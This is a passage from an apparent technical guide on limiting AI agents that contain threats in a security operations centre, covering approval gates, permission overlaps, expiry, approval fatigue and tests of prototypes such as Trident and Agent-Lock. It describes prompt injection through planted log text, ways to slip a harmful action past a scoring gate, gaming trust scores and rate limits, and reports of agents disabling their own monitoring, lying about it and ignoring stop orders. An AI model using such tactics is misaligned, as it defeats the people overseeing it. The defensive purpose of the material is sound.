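An isolated computer should still be able to reach the EDR console, but Microsoft warns that one that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to the company network, cannot reach Defender once isolated. Microsoft recommends letting Defender's traffic bypass the VPN. Some computers that reach the internet through a proxy server may also be unable to recover from isolation. The firm should isolate and release one spare machine in each kind of network before it relies on isolation.

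### Dry runs and gradual rollout

A dry run predicts the effects of an action before the software carries it out. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) tries each containment measure on a copy of the network's structure. This check is meant to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server.

Cai and colleagues measured how much such a simulation helped. They caused five kinds of fault in a test application, such as a memory leak or a wrong setting, and ran 100 trials of each. They compared a model that acted freely, a fixed rule for each fault, a model limited to five types of action, and the same limited model with the simulation and a safety gate. They measured collateral damage as the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

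| Method | Faults repaired within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting freely | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model with five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| The same model with simulation and gate | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

The closed list removed almost half of the collateral damage, and the simulation and gate removed most of the rest. The simulation averaged 8.2 seconds per action. But people reviewed 35% of the actions, and a busy SOC might not have enough analysts for that. The test covered ordinary faults, and no attacker tried to mislead the model.

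The gate has a flaw that a SOC should avoid copying. It gives each action a score of

1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r),

where B is the action's blast radius, r is how easy the action is to reverse, and B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed in the same incident. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically. Suppose a model proposes an action with a blast radius of 10 and a reversibility of 0.2. On its own, it scores 0.2 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes something with a blast radius of 100, the first action scores 0.92 and runs. A model could therefore get a harmful action through by listing it next to a worse one. Dividing by a fixed number would prevent this.

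A simulation is also limited to the activity in its data. The one in this study replays the last five minutes of activity, so it would show no harm from disabling `svc-hr` even if tomorrow's payroll run needs that account.

Gradual rollout limits the damage from unforeseen effects. To block an address across 30 firewalls, for example, the software could change one, check that its branch office still works, then change five more and finally the rest. This approach suits changes made across healthy systems better than it suits an outbreak, where each infected machine still waiting for the change can infect others.

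### Expiry and undo

An action that expires automatically does less harm if everyone forgets about it. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the agent may take only reversible actions on its own and must supply a script to undo each one. The script goes into the analyst's ticket, so the analyst can undo the action with one click. Permanent actions, such as wiping data, need a person's approval.

Undo steps can fail, so they need rehearsal. Kang and colleagues propose a time limit for reversing each action. If a rehearsal fails or exceeds that limit, the software loses permission to take the action automatically until a later rehearsal succeeds.

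The right expiry time depends on the harm from ending the action too early or too late. Releasing an infected workstation after 24 hours may restart the attack, while isolating a healthy file server for that long may stop a department's work. The firm could isolate workstations for a day and servers for an hour, warn an analyst shortly before the isolation expires, and extend it if new alerts have come from the machine.

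Other software can also end containment by accident. Microsoft's example is a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. If Defender disables an account during an attack, the program may re-enable it. On some isolated machines, changing the local firewall rules ends the isolation.

An action can also cause problems by taking effect late. If a computer is offline when someone orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. A technician might clean a laptop on Tuesday, only for Monday's order to cut it off on Wednesday. The SOC should cancel pending orders when it closes an incident.

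### Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature already uses many of these limits. Microsoft describes a collection of specialised detectors, including decision trees, neural networks and some small language models, which identify an attack and trigger a built-in response. This differs from a language model recommending actions to an analyst, but the feature is still useful evidence here because the limits on an action work the same way whatever proposed it.

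Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident. It then identifies and contains the machines and accounts the attacker controls. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually.

Microsoft says that its containment decisions have a confidence of at least 99%. It means the detectors' precision, so at least 99 of every 100 containments they trigger should be responses to real attacks. By the formula above, isolation is worthwhile at 99% unless a needless outage would cost more than 99 times as much as the attack. The figure comes from Microsoft's data as a whole, and a single organisation with unusual software could have a higher error rate. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

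When Defender finds a compromised domain controller, DNS server or DHCP server, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so the server can continue its normal work. Sharon explains that fully isolating such servers could disrupt the business. Partial containment of this kind was worthwhile for DC-01 at a 5% probability of compromise, although Defender would act only on much stronger evidence.

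Defender can disable an account completely, or it can take the milder step of "containing" the user, which blocks remote logins and file access on the machines Defender protects but leaves the account active. When Defender contains a user automatically, it lifts the restriction within five days.

Full automatic isolation is newer and applies only to workstations. Microsoft began previewing it in May 2026. In a case Microsoft published, an employee of the sales company QNET opened a malicious file, and Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert. Defender took 102 of those seconds to decide and 12 to carry out the isolation, so a check that added a few seconds would have made little difference.

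Organisations can exclude accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from these automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because an exclusion weakens protection against serious attacks. An excluded machine is also a good place for an attacker to hide. But a hospital may have a computer in an operating theatre that must not go offline even for a minute. Excluding such a machine makes sense if a person receives its alerts immediately.

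Microsoft's configuration guide states that attack disruption can act without approval on device groups set to the "Semi" automation levels. This is easy to miss because one of those levels is called "Semi - require approval for all folders". Only "No automated response" excludes a group from attack disruption, and that setting also turns off automated investigations.

### When an attacker triggers the containment

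Automated containment gives an attacker a new way to cause an outage. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute research paper, describes attackers who deliberately trigger an organisation's defences to lock out its own staff.

Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and simulated an intruder working through several of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender responded by disabling all 18, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could use the domain.

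Better detection might not have prevented this. The simulated intruder was active on the network, so Defender may have been right about many of the accounts. A precision of 99% measures how often individual decisions are correct, not the combined effect of acting on all of them. The test shows that this failure is possible, but a network of 18 accounts cannot show how likely it is in a company with thousands.

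An agent can cause a mass lockout even when there is no attack. Kang and colleagues describe a scenario in which maintenance causes a server's clock to drift. Employees' one-time login codes depend on the time, so many codes fail at once. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes every account's credentials. Kang and colleagues blame several gaps, including the lack of any limit on blast radius. They would remove the agent's ability to revoke credentials en masse and have it use milder measures, such as slowing down login attempts or asking users for a second proof of identity.

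Enriquez also found that containment can confuse security analysts. In a real incident in spring 2025, an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise their own software had done this, so they thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in senior managers. Automated actions should therefore appear in the analysts' main incident view, with a clear label and the reason for each one.

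Microsoft told CSO Online it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and a few extra minutes can matter in a serious attack. It recommends targeted exclusions instead of switching the feature off, and says customers can reverse any automated action. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, said the feature is most important for organisations with small security teams, but that attackers could exploit it to lock out administrators if it isn't configured carefully.

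Reversing an action requires someone who can still log in. To release a contained user, for example, an analyst needs one of the most powerful administrator roles in Microsoft's cloud service. If the same incident has disabled the accounts of everyone with that role, nobody can release the user.

In the invented firm, a budget would stop the software after the first few accounts and call a person, and the reachability check would prevent it from disabling the last working administrator's account. But if the attacker controls that account, the check would leave the attacker with access. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping an emergency administrator account that nobody uses for daily work, with its password in a safe. Automation never disables this account, and any login to it sets off an alarm.

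## User authority and human approval

The junior analyst who asked about WS-114 may isolate workstations but not domain controllers. The program that carries out the model's proposals can isolate any machine in the firm, because it serves everyone in the SOC. If it uses its own permissions to carry out the analyst's request, the analyst can take the domain controller DC-01 offline without being authorized to.

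### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own permissions to do something for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to the directory where it saved usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's.

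Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the company's permission to save statistics and the user's permission to save output, but it had no way to indicate which permission it was using.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right as a result. Isolating DC-01 for the junior analyst meets all four, even if the analyst means no harm and isolating the server is the correct response.

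An attacker can also instruct the model in place of the user by planting text in a log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this attack, known as prompt injection, as a version of the same problem. The planted text has no authority, but a model that follows it acts with the authority of the person it works for. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the head of the SOC is using the model than when a junior analyst is.

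*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are common software for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools a model has, but by default none of them checks whether the values in each call are authorised. In a demonstration, a scripted model output requested that a merchant's payments be redirected to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried out the simulated change. The paper's own program, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts. ScopeGate's published algorithm doesn't check which user made the request, so a SOC would need a separate list for each role.

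### The overlap of four permissions

A SOC can avoid the problem by running an action only when it belongs to four sets at once:

permitted actions = user ∩ agent ∩ policy ∩ incident.

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The user's set contains what that person could do without the model, and the agent's set contains what the firm lets the agent do for any user. The policy set contains what the written rules allow in the current circumstances. The incident set contains actions on the machines and accounts under investigation.

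| Proposed action | Analyst may do it | Agent may do it | Policy allows it | Incident covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate WS-114 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run |
| Isolate DC-01 | No | Yes | Only with approval | Yes | Ask the head of the SOC |
| Isolate WS-260, which has an alert in another incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Run a typed command on WS-114 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The analyst does it by hand |
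| Reconnect WS-114 before restoring it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

If the head of the SOC approves isolating DC-01, their authority replaces the analyst's for that action only. The other three sets still apply, so the approval cannot extend to a machine outside the incident.

Requiring both the user's rights and the policy to allow an action also limits the damage from configuration mistakes. If an engineer gives the agent too many rights, a junior analyst who lacks those rights still cannot use them through the agent. This works best when the firm records what users may do separately from what policy allows. If the EDR console has only one role for all analysts, the rule about domain controllers exists only in the policy, and an error there leaves no protection.

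### Credentials for a single action

The program that runs actions should have its own account, separate from those used by the analysts and by the server that runs the model. Nobody should use that account for anything else, so a login from an unexpected machine is a clear warning sign. The log should record both the program and the user it acted for, for example that the program isolated WS-114 on behalf of the junior analyst.

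That account does not need permanent administrator rights. Once an action has passed the firm's checks, a separate service can give the program a short-lived credential for that action alone.

| Field | Value for isolating WS-114 |
|---|---|
| On behalf of | The junior analyst |
| Issued to | The program that runs actions |
| Action and target | `isolate_host`, WS-114 |
| Incident | The number of the open incident |
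| Validity | One use within five minutes |

Hardy proposed a similar solution for the compiler. The user would give the compiler a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give.

A short-lived credential is also less useful to a thief. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists stolen and reused credentials among the main threats to systems of AI agents, and requires that each agent's authority be traceable to permission granted by a person. If the EDR software offers only keys that work on every machine, the program has to hold one and enforce the narrower limits itself.

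Issuing rights on demand can fail during a serious attack. If the service that issues credentials relies on the domain controllers, it may stop working when an attacker disables them, and the program then cannot contain anything. The service should be able to run without the domain controllers, and analysts should keep manual access to the EDR console.

A model may also hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that reads suspicious emails. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that an agent cannot increase its authority or keep using withdrawn authority if each handover can only narrow the permissions and the system checks them at each use. It also proves that permission checks that ignore content cannot prevent leaks through a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. For example, a credential that lets the firm's model submit files to a public malware scanner lets it submit a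 confidential contract as well as a virus.

Permissions can change while agents are working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents that are already running, and that agents may continue after the agent supervising them has stopped. When an analyst's shift ends, the firm's software should pause every agent working on the analyst's behalf until a colleague takes over the incident.

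### Runs that no user started

A SOC may start the model automatically when an alert arrives, even when no analyst is on duty. Without a user, there are no user rights to include in the overlap, so the model cannot run any action. An engineer could substitute the rights of whoever connected the model to the SOC's tools, but those rights are probably broad, and the actions would be logged under the name of someone who was not working at the time.

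It is safer to write a separate grant for automatic runs, with a named owner and an end date. The grant could cover any action that software may take without human approval under the firm's criticality tiers.

An automatic run should not gain an analyst's rights just because the analyst opens the case in the morning. Text planted in the overnight logs may already have influenced the model, and the extra rights would make that influence more dangerous. The analyst can instead start a new run that can read the stored evidence but not the earlier run's conclusions.

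### Why a conversation cannot grant authority

Models can also misread what a user has authorised. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

Suppose the junior analyst types "the boss is fine with taking servers offline tonight". This may be true or a misunderstanding, and it does not mention DC-01. An attacker could also write the same words in a ticket. The firm's program should ignore them and look for an approval that the head of the SOC recorded while logged in.

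An instruction to be careful is not a reliable limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Because an agent may ignore a typed order, an analyst needs a stop button that withdraws the agent's credentials.

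A user's words can still help narrow what an agent may do, but researchers disagree about whether a model should turn those words into rules. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even when people prepare it in advance, because planted text could corrupt the rules along with the action. Trident lets a model write some of the rules but restricts what that model reads and checks its output against limits a person wrote.

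### How Trident limits both the agent and the user

*Trident* (November 2026) describes an agent system with three layers of policy. Its running example is an agent that handles requests from a caterer.

| Layer | Who writes it | Example in the paper | Possible use in the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root policy | An administrator, before the system goes into use | Pay at most $5,000, and only to a supplier on file | Isolate only workstations that have an alert |
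| Task ceiling | A model, from the user's request | Make one payment | Isolate only WS-114 |
| Task policy | The same model, within the ceiling | Make no payment until the agent has looked up the supplier | Do not isolate WS-114 until the agent has fetched the alert |

An action that passes all three layers runs automatically. The user can approve an action that exceeds the task ceiling or task policy, but nobody can approve one that the root policy forbids.

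Trident divides the work among three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no permissions. A third model writes the rules and receives only trusted information, including the user's request, the root policy and the list of tools. Ordinary software checks every output.

The planner can ask the reading model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The software measures in bits how much each answer could influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Signals such as failed calls have a separate budget. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most

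2^(β + σ)

sequences of visible steps, for a fixed task and fixed random choices. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

With budgets of zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence, but budgets totalling 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The median test task used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone. The researchers set the budgets so high that they never stopped a task, so they credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

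The researchers tested Trident on 45 office tasks that required reading untrusted text. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 12.9 to 68.1% of runs, depending on the model. With Trident, the rate was 3.4 to 4.8% when the software granted every approval request. No attack succeeded when the researchers assumed the user would refuse every request that showed the attacker's action. With an actual user, the rate would probably fall between these two results. The researchers deliberately used older models because the newest ones resist the kinds of attack in such tests.

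Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of the tasks under attack. It completed 22.0% to 41.4% of the 18 tasks where the untrusted text determined which actions to take. Investigating an incident is most like these 18 tasks, because each finding affects the next step. A run took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The firm would need to change Trident's approval rule for the DC-01 decision. If every value in a call comes from a trusted source, the software approves the call on the user's behalf without showing it to anyone. DC-01's name comes from a trusted login record, so if the root policy allowed domain controllers to be isolated, the system could isolate DC-01 without asking. The rule is reasonable protection against planted text, but it does not account for an analyst who lacks the authority to isolate DC-01. The firm would also need a separate root policy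 for each role and a way to send requests to the head of the SOC.

### What the approver sees

An approval is useful only if the approver has enough information to recognise a bad request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

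Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
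| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding information seems to have helped more than reorganising it. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but it could plausibly range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps with the linked screen, and the same number with the log. The volunteers were not security analysts, and half of their requests were unsafe, a much higher share than a SOC approver would normally see.

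The head of the SOC might receive this request.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate DC-01 for one hour |
| Requested by | The junior analyst, using the model |
| Evidence | An alert about a login from the user of WS-114, with a link to the record |
| Not yet known | Whether the login was planned maintenance |
| Effect if mistaken | Some software cannot log in, but two other domain controllers remain |
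| Milder option | Block selected connections to DC-01 |
| Undo step | `release_host`, or an analyst in the EDR console |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from stored records. It can show the model's explanation separately, labelled as opinion. A convincing explanation may make an approver less careful, even if an attacker planted the diagnosis behind it. Hossain and colleagues had their screen describe an action's effect without giving a verdict, so that the reviewer still had to decide.

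### Approving one exact action

An approval should apply only to the action shown on the screen. The program can store a digital fingerprint of the action and all its parameters with the approval. If the model later changes DC-01 to DC-02, or one hour to one day, the fingerprint will not match and the program will require a new approval. *Trident* similarly fixes the values before requesting approval, permits the call once and rechecks the root policy before running it.

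Approvals also need to expire. At 14:10, the head of the SOC might approve isolating DC-01 because the other two domain controllers are working. If DC-02 fails at 14:15, the same isolation becomes much more dangerous. An approval with a ten-minute limit would still be valid, so the program should also repeat the reachability and budget checks immediately before it acts.

The firm could require two approvers, neither of them the requester, for actions that are especially hard to undo, such as wiping a domain controller. If each approver accepted 24.2% of unsafe requests, as the volunteers did with the best screen, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only about 6%. But both would accept only 74% of legitimate requests, compared with 85.8% for one approver. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, because they would be reading the same evidence. Reaching two approvers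 also takes longer, so the rule suits repairs better than urgent containment.

An emergency override lets a named person act without the usual approval. The firm could require a separate login and a written reason, alert other managers immediately, end the override after an hour and review it the next day. The model should have no way to request or use an override. The override should leave some other limits in place, because a person under pressure could still disable the last administrator account by mistake.

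The firm also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can make the program act without review by triggering alerts while the approvers are asleep. But treating silence as refusal lets an attacker continue until morning. The program should call a deputy after a few minutes and then another manager, and it can take a milder action while it waits.

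For DC-01, the firm's tiers let software block selected connections without approval. In the earlier cost example, blocking them provided most of the benefit of full isolation even at a 70% probability of compromise, so the firm loses little while it looks for someone who can approve the rest of the isolation.

### Zeltser's autonomy levels and matrix

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a way to decide which actions need approval. It defines authority as what an agent may do and autonomy as how independently the agent may do it. Its five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars, would apply to the firm as follows.

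| Level | Meaning | Example in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person does all the work | Disconnecting the firm from the internet |
| 1. Advisory | AI recommends, and a person acts | Rebuilding a domain controller |
| 2. Supervised | AI acts after a person approves each action | Isolating a domain controller |
| 3. Conditional | AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | Isolating up to 10 workstations an hour |
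| 4. Independent | AI acts alone, and a person audits the results | Collecting evidence |

In a summary for SANS, Zeltser identifies the step from Supervised to Conditional as the largest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. The level of authority should depend on how much damage a mistake could do and how quickly someone could reverse it. For example, an agent that deletes phishing emails might need supervision, but it could work more independently if it moved them to a recoverable folder.

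The matrix is a table with a row for each type of work. A row for containing compromised computers might contain these entries.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Evidence collection: Independent. Workstation isolation: Conditional. Domain controller isolation: Supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of endpoint security |
| Gate | The head of the SOC approves domain controllers, and any analyst on duty can release a workstation |
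| Residual risk | A healthy workstation may go offline for up to a day, but the hourly limit caps the number |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two mistaken isolations in a quarter, a new model version, or 2 February 2027 |

Many organisations have no such record. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. A firm that has a record still has to put each row into its policy engine and tool permissions, because writing the decisions down does not enforce them.

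Zeltser divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. These categories are too coarse for containment, because isolating WS-114 and isolating DC-01 are presumably both forms of writing. The firm has to base the level of approval on the importance of the target as well as the type of action.

An agent should earn more autonomy through its record under supervision, but that record can be misleading. If the agent isolates 100 machines without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%. And if approvers accept requests without reading them, nobody may notice the mistakes. Before the firm gives the agent more autonomy, an analyst who did not approve the original actions should check a sample of them.

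### Do people catch bad requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company found strong signs of it among users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness.

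Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check by another model blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results come from a company that wants customers to use the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval but noted that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and isolating a domain controller is such a change.

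Other evidence suggests that reviewers become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code from AI agents. Among those who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers had changed, but all the agents may also have improved. The sample was too small to separate the two explanations.

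Some users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the action would do.

Yan found better results for human approval when there were fewer requests. The study simulated a day with 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded what the user had asked for. One group of participants approved or refused each action. Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". A third group relied on an automated reviewer. Compared with the group that wrote rules, the group that judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions,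 and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more.

The rules did not help much because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. None of the 113 participants had a professional software background, so a security team might write better rules. But setting every difficult case to "ask" would only postpone the decision until someone has less time to make it.

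These studies are compatible if people make a few decisions carefully but become careless when there are many. A SOC should therefore reserve approvals for uncommon, serious actions. Rules like SOCpilot's, which would have held more than half of the models' plans for approval, could soon exhaust a small team. Even with *Trident*, which requested about one approval per attacked office task, only 5.7 to 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action. An approver who almost always has good reason to approve may stop looking for exceptions.

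Asking for approval of a whole plan would reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 agent systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean better security. A plan for DC-01 would need to list each exact action, or the approver could authorize something they never considered.

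### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Some security professionals think that human approval is too slow. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for AI that responds at machine speed, and TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon have thousands of agents to oversee. Finding the right manager at night could easily take longer than the 128 seconds Defender took to isolate the computer at QNET. But a fast mistake can be serious, as in Enriquez's test, where automatic containment disabled every account on the network.

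The earlier cost formula can be adapted to compare these risks. As before, p is the probability that the machine is compromised, C is the cost of isolating it needlessly, and L is the loss if the SOC does nothing. Let q be the share of mistaken isolations that the approver stops, and d the share of the loss that occurs during the wait. Asking for approval is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × C × q > p × L × d.

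The left side is the average saving from avoiding mistaken isolations, and the right side is the average cost of waiting. Suppose the approver stops 75% of mistakes, about the same share as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best screen. The table uses the firm's invented costs to show how much of the loss can occur during the wait before approval stops being worthwhile.

| Action | Probability of compromise | Limit on d |
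|---|---|---|
| Isolate WS-114 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Isolate DC-01 | 20% | 33% |
| Isolate DC-01 | 70% | 3.6% |

The software should isolate WS-114 immediately, because almost any delay does more harm than the mistakes an approver would prevent. For DC-01, approval makes sense when the evidence is weak but becomes harder to justify as the evidence strengthens. Blocking selected connections first gives the approver more time. If that prevents 80% of the loss, the limit at a 70% probability of compromise rises from 3.6% to about 17%.

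The formula assumes that the approver never refuses a correct isolation, but the volunteers refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. At a 70% probability of compromise, an approver who refused more than 3.6% of correct isolations of DC-01 would do more harm than good, even if every answer were instant. The head of the SOC should be more accurate than a volunteer, but the firm has to measure this, which it can do by occasionally sending the approvers realistic test requests, some correct and some mistaken, that the program will never carry out.

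## Tests of complete systems

Testing each check separately doesn't show how well they work together. One check may catch what another misses, but a series of checks may also block so much that the model is of little use. Several research prototypes combine many of the checks that the invented firm uses, but none of their tests took place in a working SOC.

### Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents

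*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, February 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a three-stage program that sits between a model and the SOC's tools.

- **Cleaning the logs.** Before the model reads a log, Agent-Lock removes text that looks like an instruction from fields that outsiders can write. It also labels each field with its source.
- **Checking the proposal.** The model returns an action, a target, the supporting evidence and an undo step in a fixed format. Rules compare these with the inventory, the staff directory and the record of approved changes. A high-impact action also needs evidence from a source with a high enough trust score.
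- **Checking the sequence.** Agent-Lock limits how many disruptive actions run in a given period and blocks any sequence that would cut off the login or monitoring systems.

Addington ran 50 synthetic cases five times each with GPT-4. The cases combined attack data from a public network traffic dataset with made-up log records.

| Cases | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With a format check | With Agent-Lock |
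|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real threats | Correct action carried out | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 15 unusual but mostly harmless events | Wrong or destructive action carried out | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 prompt injections and 5 false logs that implicate internal machines | Wrong or destructive action carried out | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The format check helped little because a model can express a harmful action in the correct format. Agent-Lock stopped all the wrong actions but also rejected 6% of the valid ones. Its checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, compared with the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to answer.

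In a separate test, Addington switched off the provenance check, and eight of the ten prompt injections succeeded, compared with none when the check was on. This supports checking provenance, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. Eight successes would be more than half of the 15 adversarial cases, yet GPT-4 with no guard failed in only 22% of runs. The two tests probably counted success differently, but the paper does not explain the gap.

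The experiments measured only the second stage. They therefore provide no evidence about whether the limits on sequences work.

### What Agent-Lock's proof covers

Addington also offers a proof that no action Agent-Lock allows can disrupt a Tier 0 machine. It depends on one rule:

block the action if its type is in D and its target is in Tier 0.

D is the set of disruptive actions, such as isolating or shutting down a machine, revoking a user's access and changing access rules. The proof makes three assumptions.

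1. The inventory labels every Tier 0 machine correctly, and Agent-Lock treats unknown machines as Tier 0.
2. The SOC's tools do exactly what they are told, with no side effects that Agent-Lock has not modelled.
3. An attacker can alter at most one log record per decision and cannot change the inventory or Agent-Lock's code.

An action runs only if the rules allow it. The planted text may change what the model proposes, but it cannot change the rules or the target's tier. Agent-Lock therefore blocks any proposal to isolate DC-01, whatever the log contains.

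The limit of one altered record is unnecessary because the rule does not use the logs. Its output would be the same even if the attacker had written all of them.

The proof covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to actions aimed directly at a critical machine. If DC-01 ran as a virtual machine on a server that the firm ranks as Tier 1, the rule would allow isolating that server, which would also cut off DC-01. The second assumption excludes this case if Agent-Lock has no record of the dependency, but that is when a SOC most needs protection. The sequence stage is meant to catch such indirect effects when Agent-Lock does have a record of the dependency, but Addington did not test that stage.

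The list of disruptive actions can also be incomplete. Agent-Lock supports blocking an address and ending a process, but the theorem's examples include neither. Blocking DC-01's address could take that machine offline. The Tier 0 rule in the published sample code is even narrower, covering only isolation and shutdown, so it would let the model revoke a critical administrator's access. A SOC can avoid such gaps by listing the few actions that software may take on Tier 0 machines and denying everything else.

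The tier labels may also be out of date. Agent-Lock copies them from the inventory every hour and can keep each copy for another hour. If the firm turned an ordinary server into a domain controller, Agent-Lock could keep using the old label for almost two hours.

### Trust scores that an attacker can raise

For machines below Tier 0, Agent-Lock relies partly on the trust score of each evidence source. After an incident, it updates the score as follows:

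new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome.

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved reliable and 0 if not, and η sets how quickly the score changes. Addington shows that these updates cannot weaken the Tier 0 rule, which ignores trust, and that bad outcomes make the other rules stricter, though good outcomes loosen them.

Suppose a source starts at 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and η is 0.1. After nine good outcomes in a row, the score reaches 0.81. An attacker could cause nine genuine but unimportant alerts through a field that outsiders can write to, then use the same field for a false alert. A bad outcome would lower the score to 0.73, but only after the damage. The firm could prevent this by setting a cap below the threshold on the score of any field that outsiders can write to.

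Another weakness of the sample code is that it reads the name of the evidence source from the model's proposal instead of a stored record.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a gate that hides dangerous tools until the system's records show that the agent has authorisation. No injection succeeded while the source of those records was protected, but 25% succeeded when the attacker could write a forged authorisation into the records.

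Agent-Lock's sequence rules also need testing against patient attackers. One rule escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. An agent that took one such action every 20 seconds would never trigger the rule but would take 180 actions an hour, so the separate action budget would have to stop it.

### GIRA and its scripted planner

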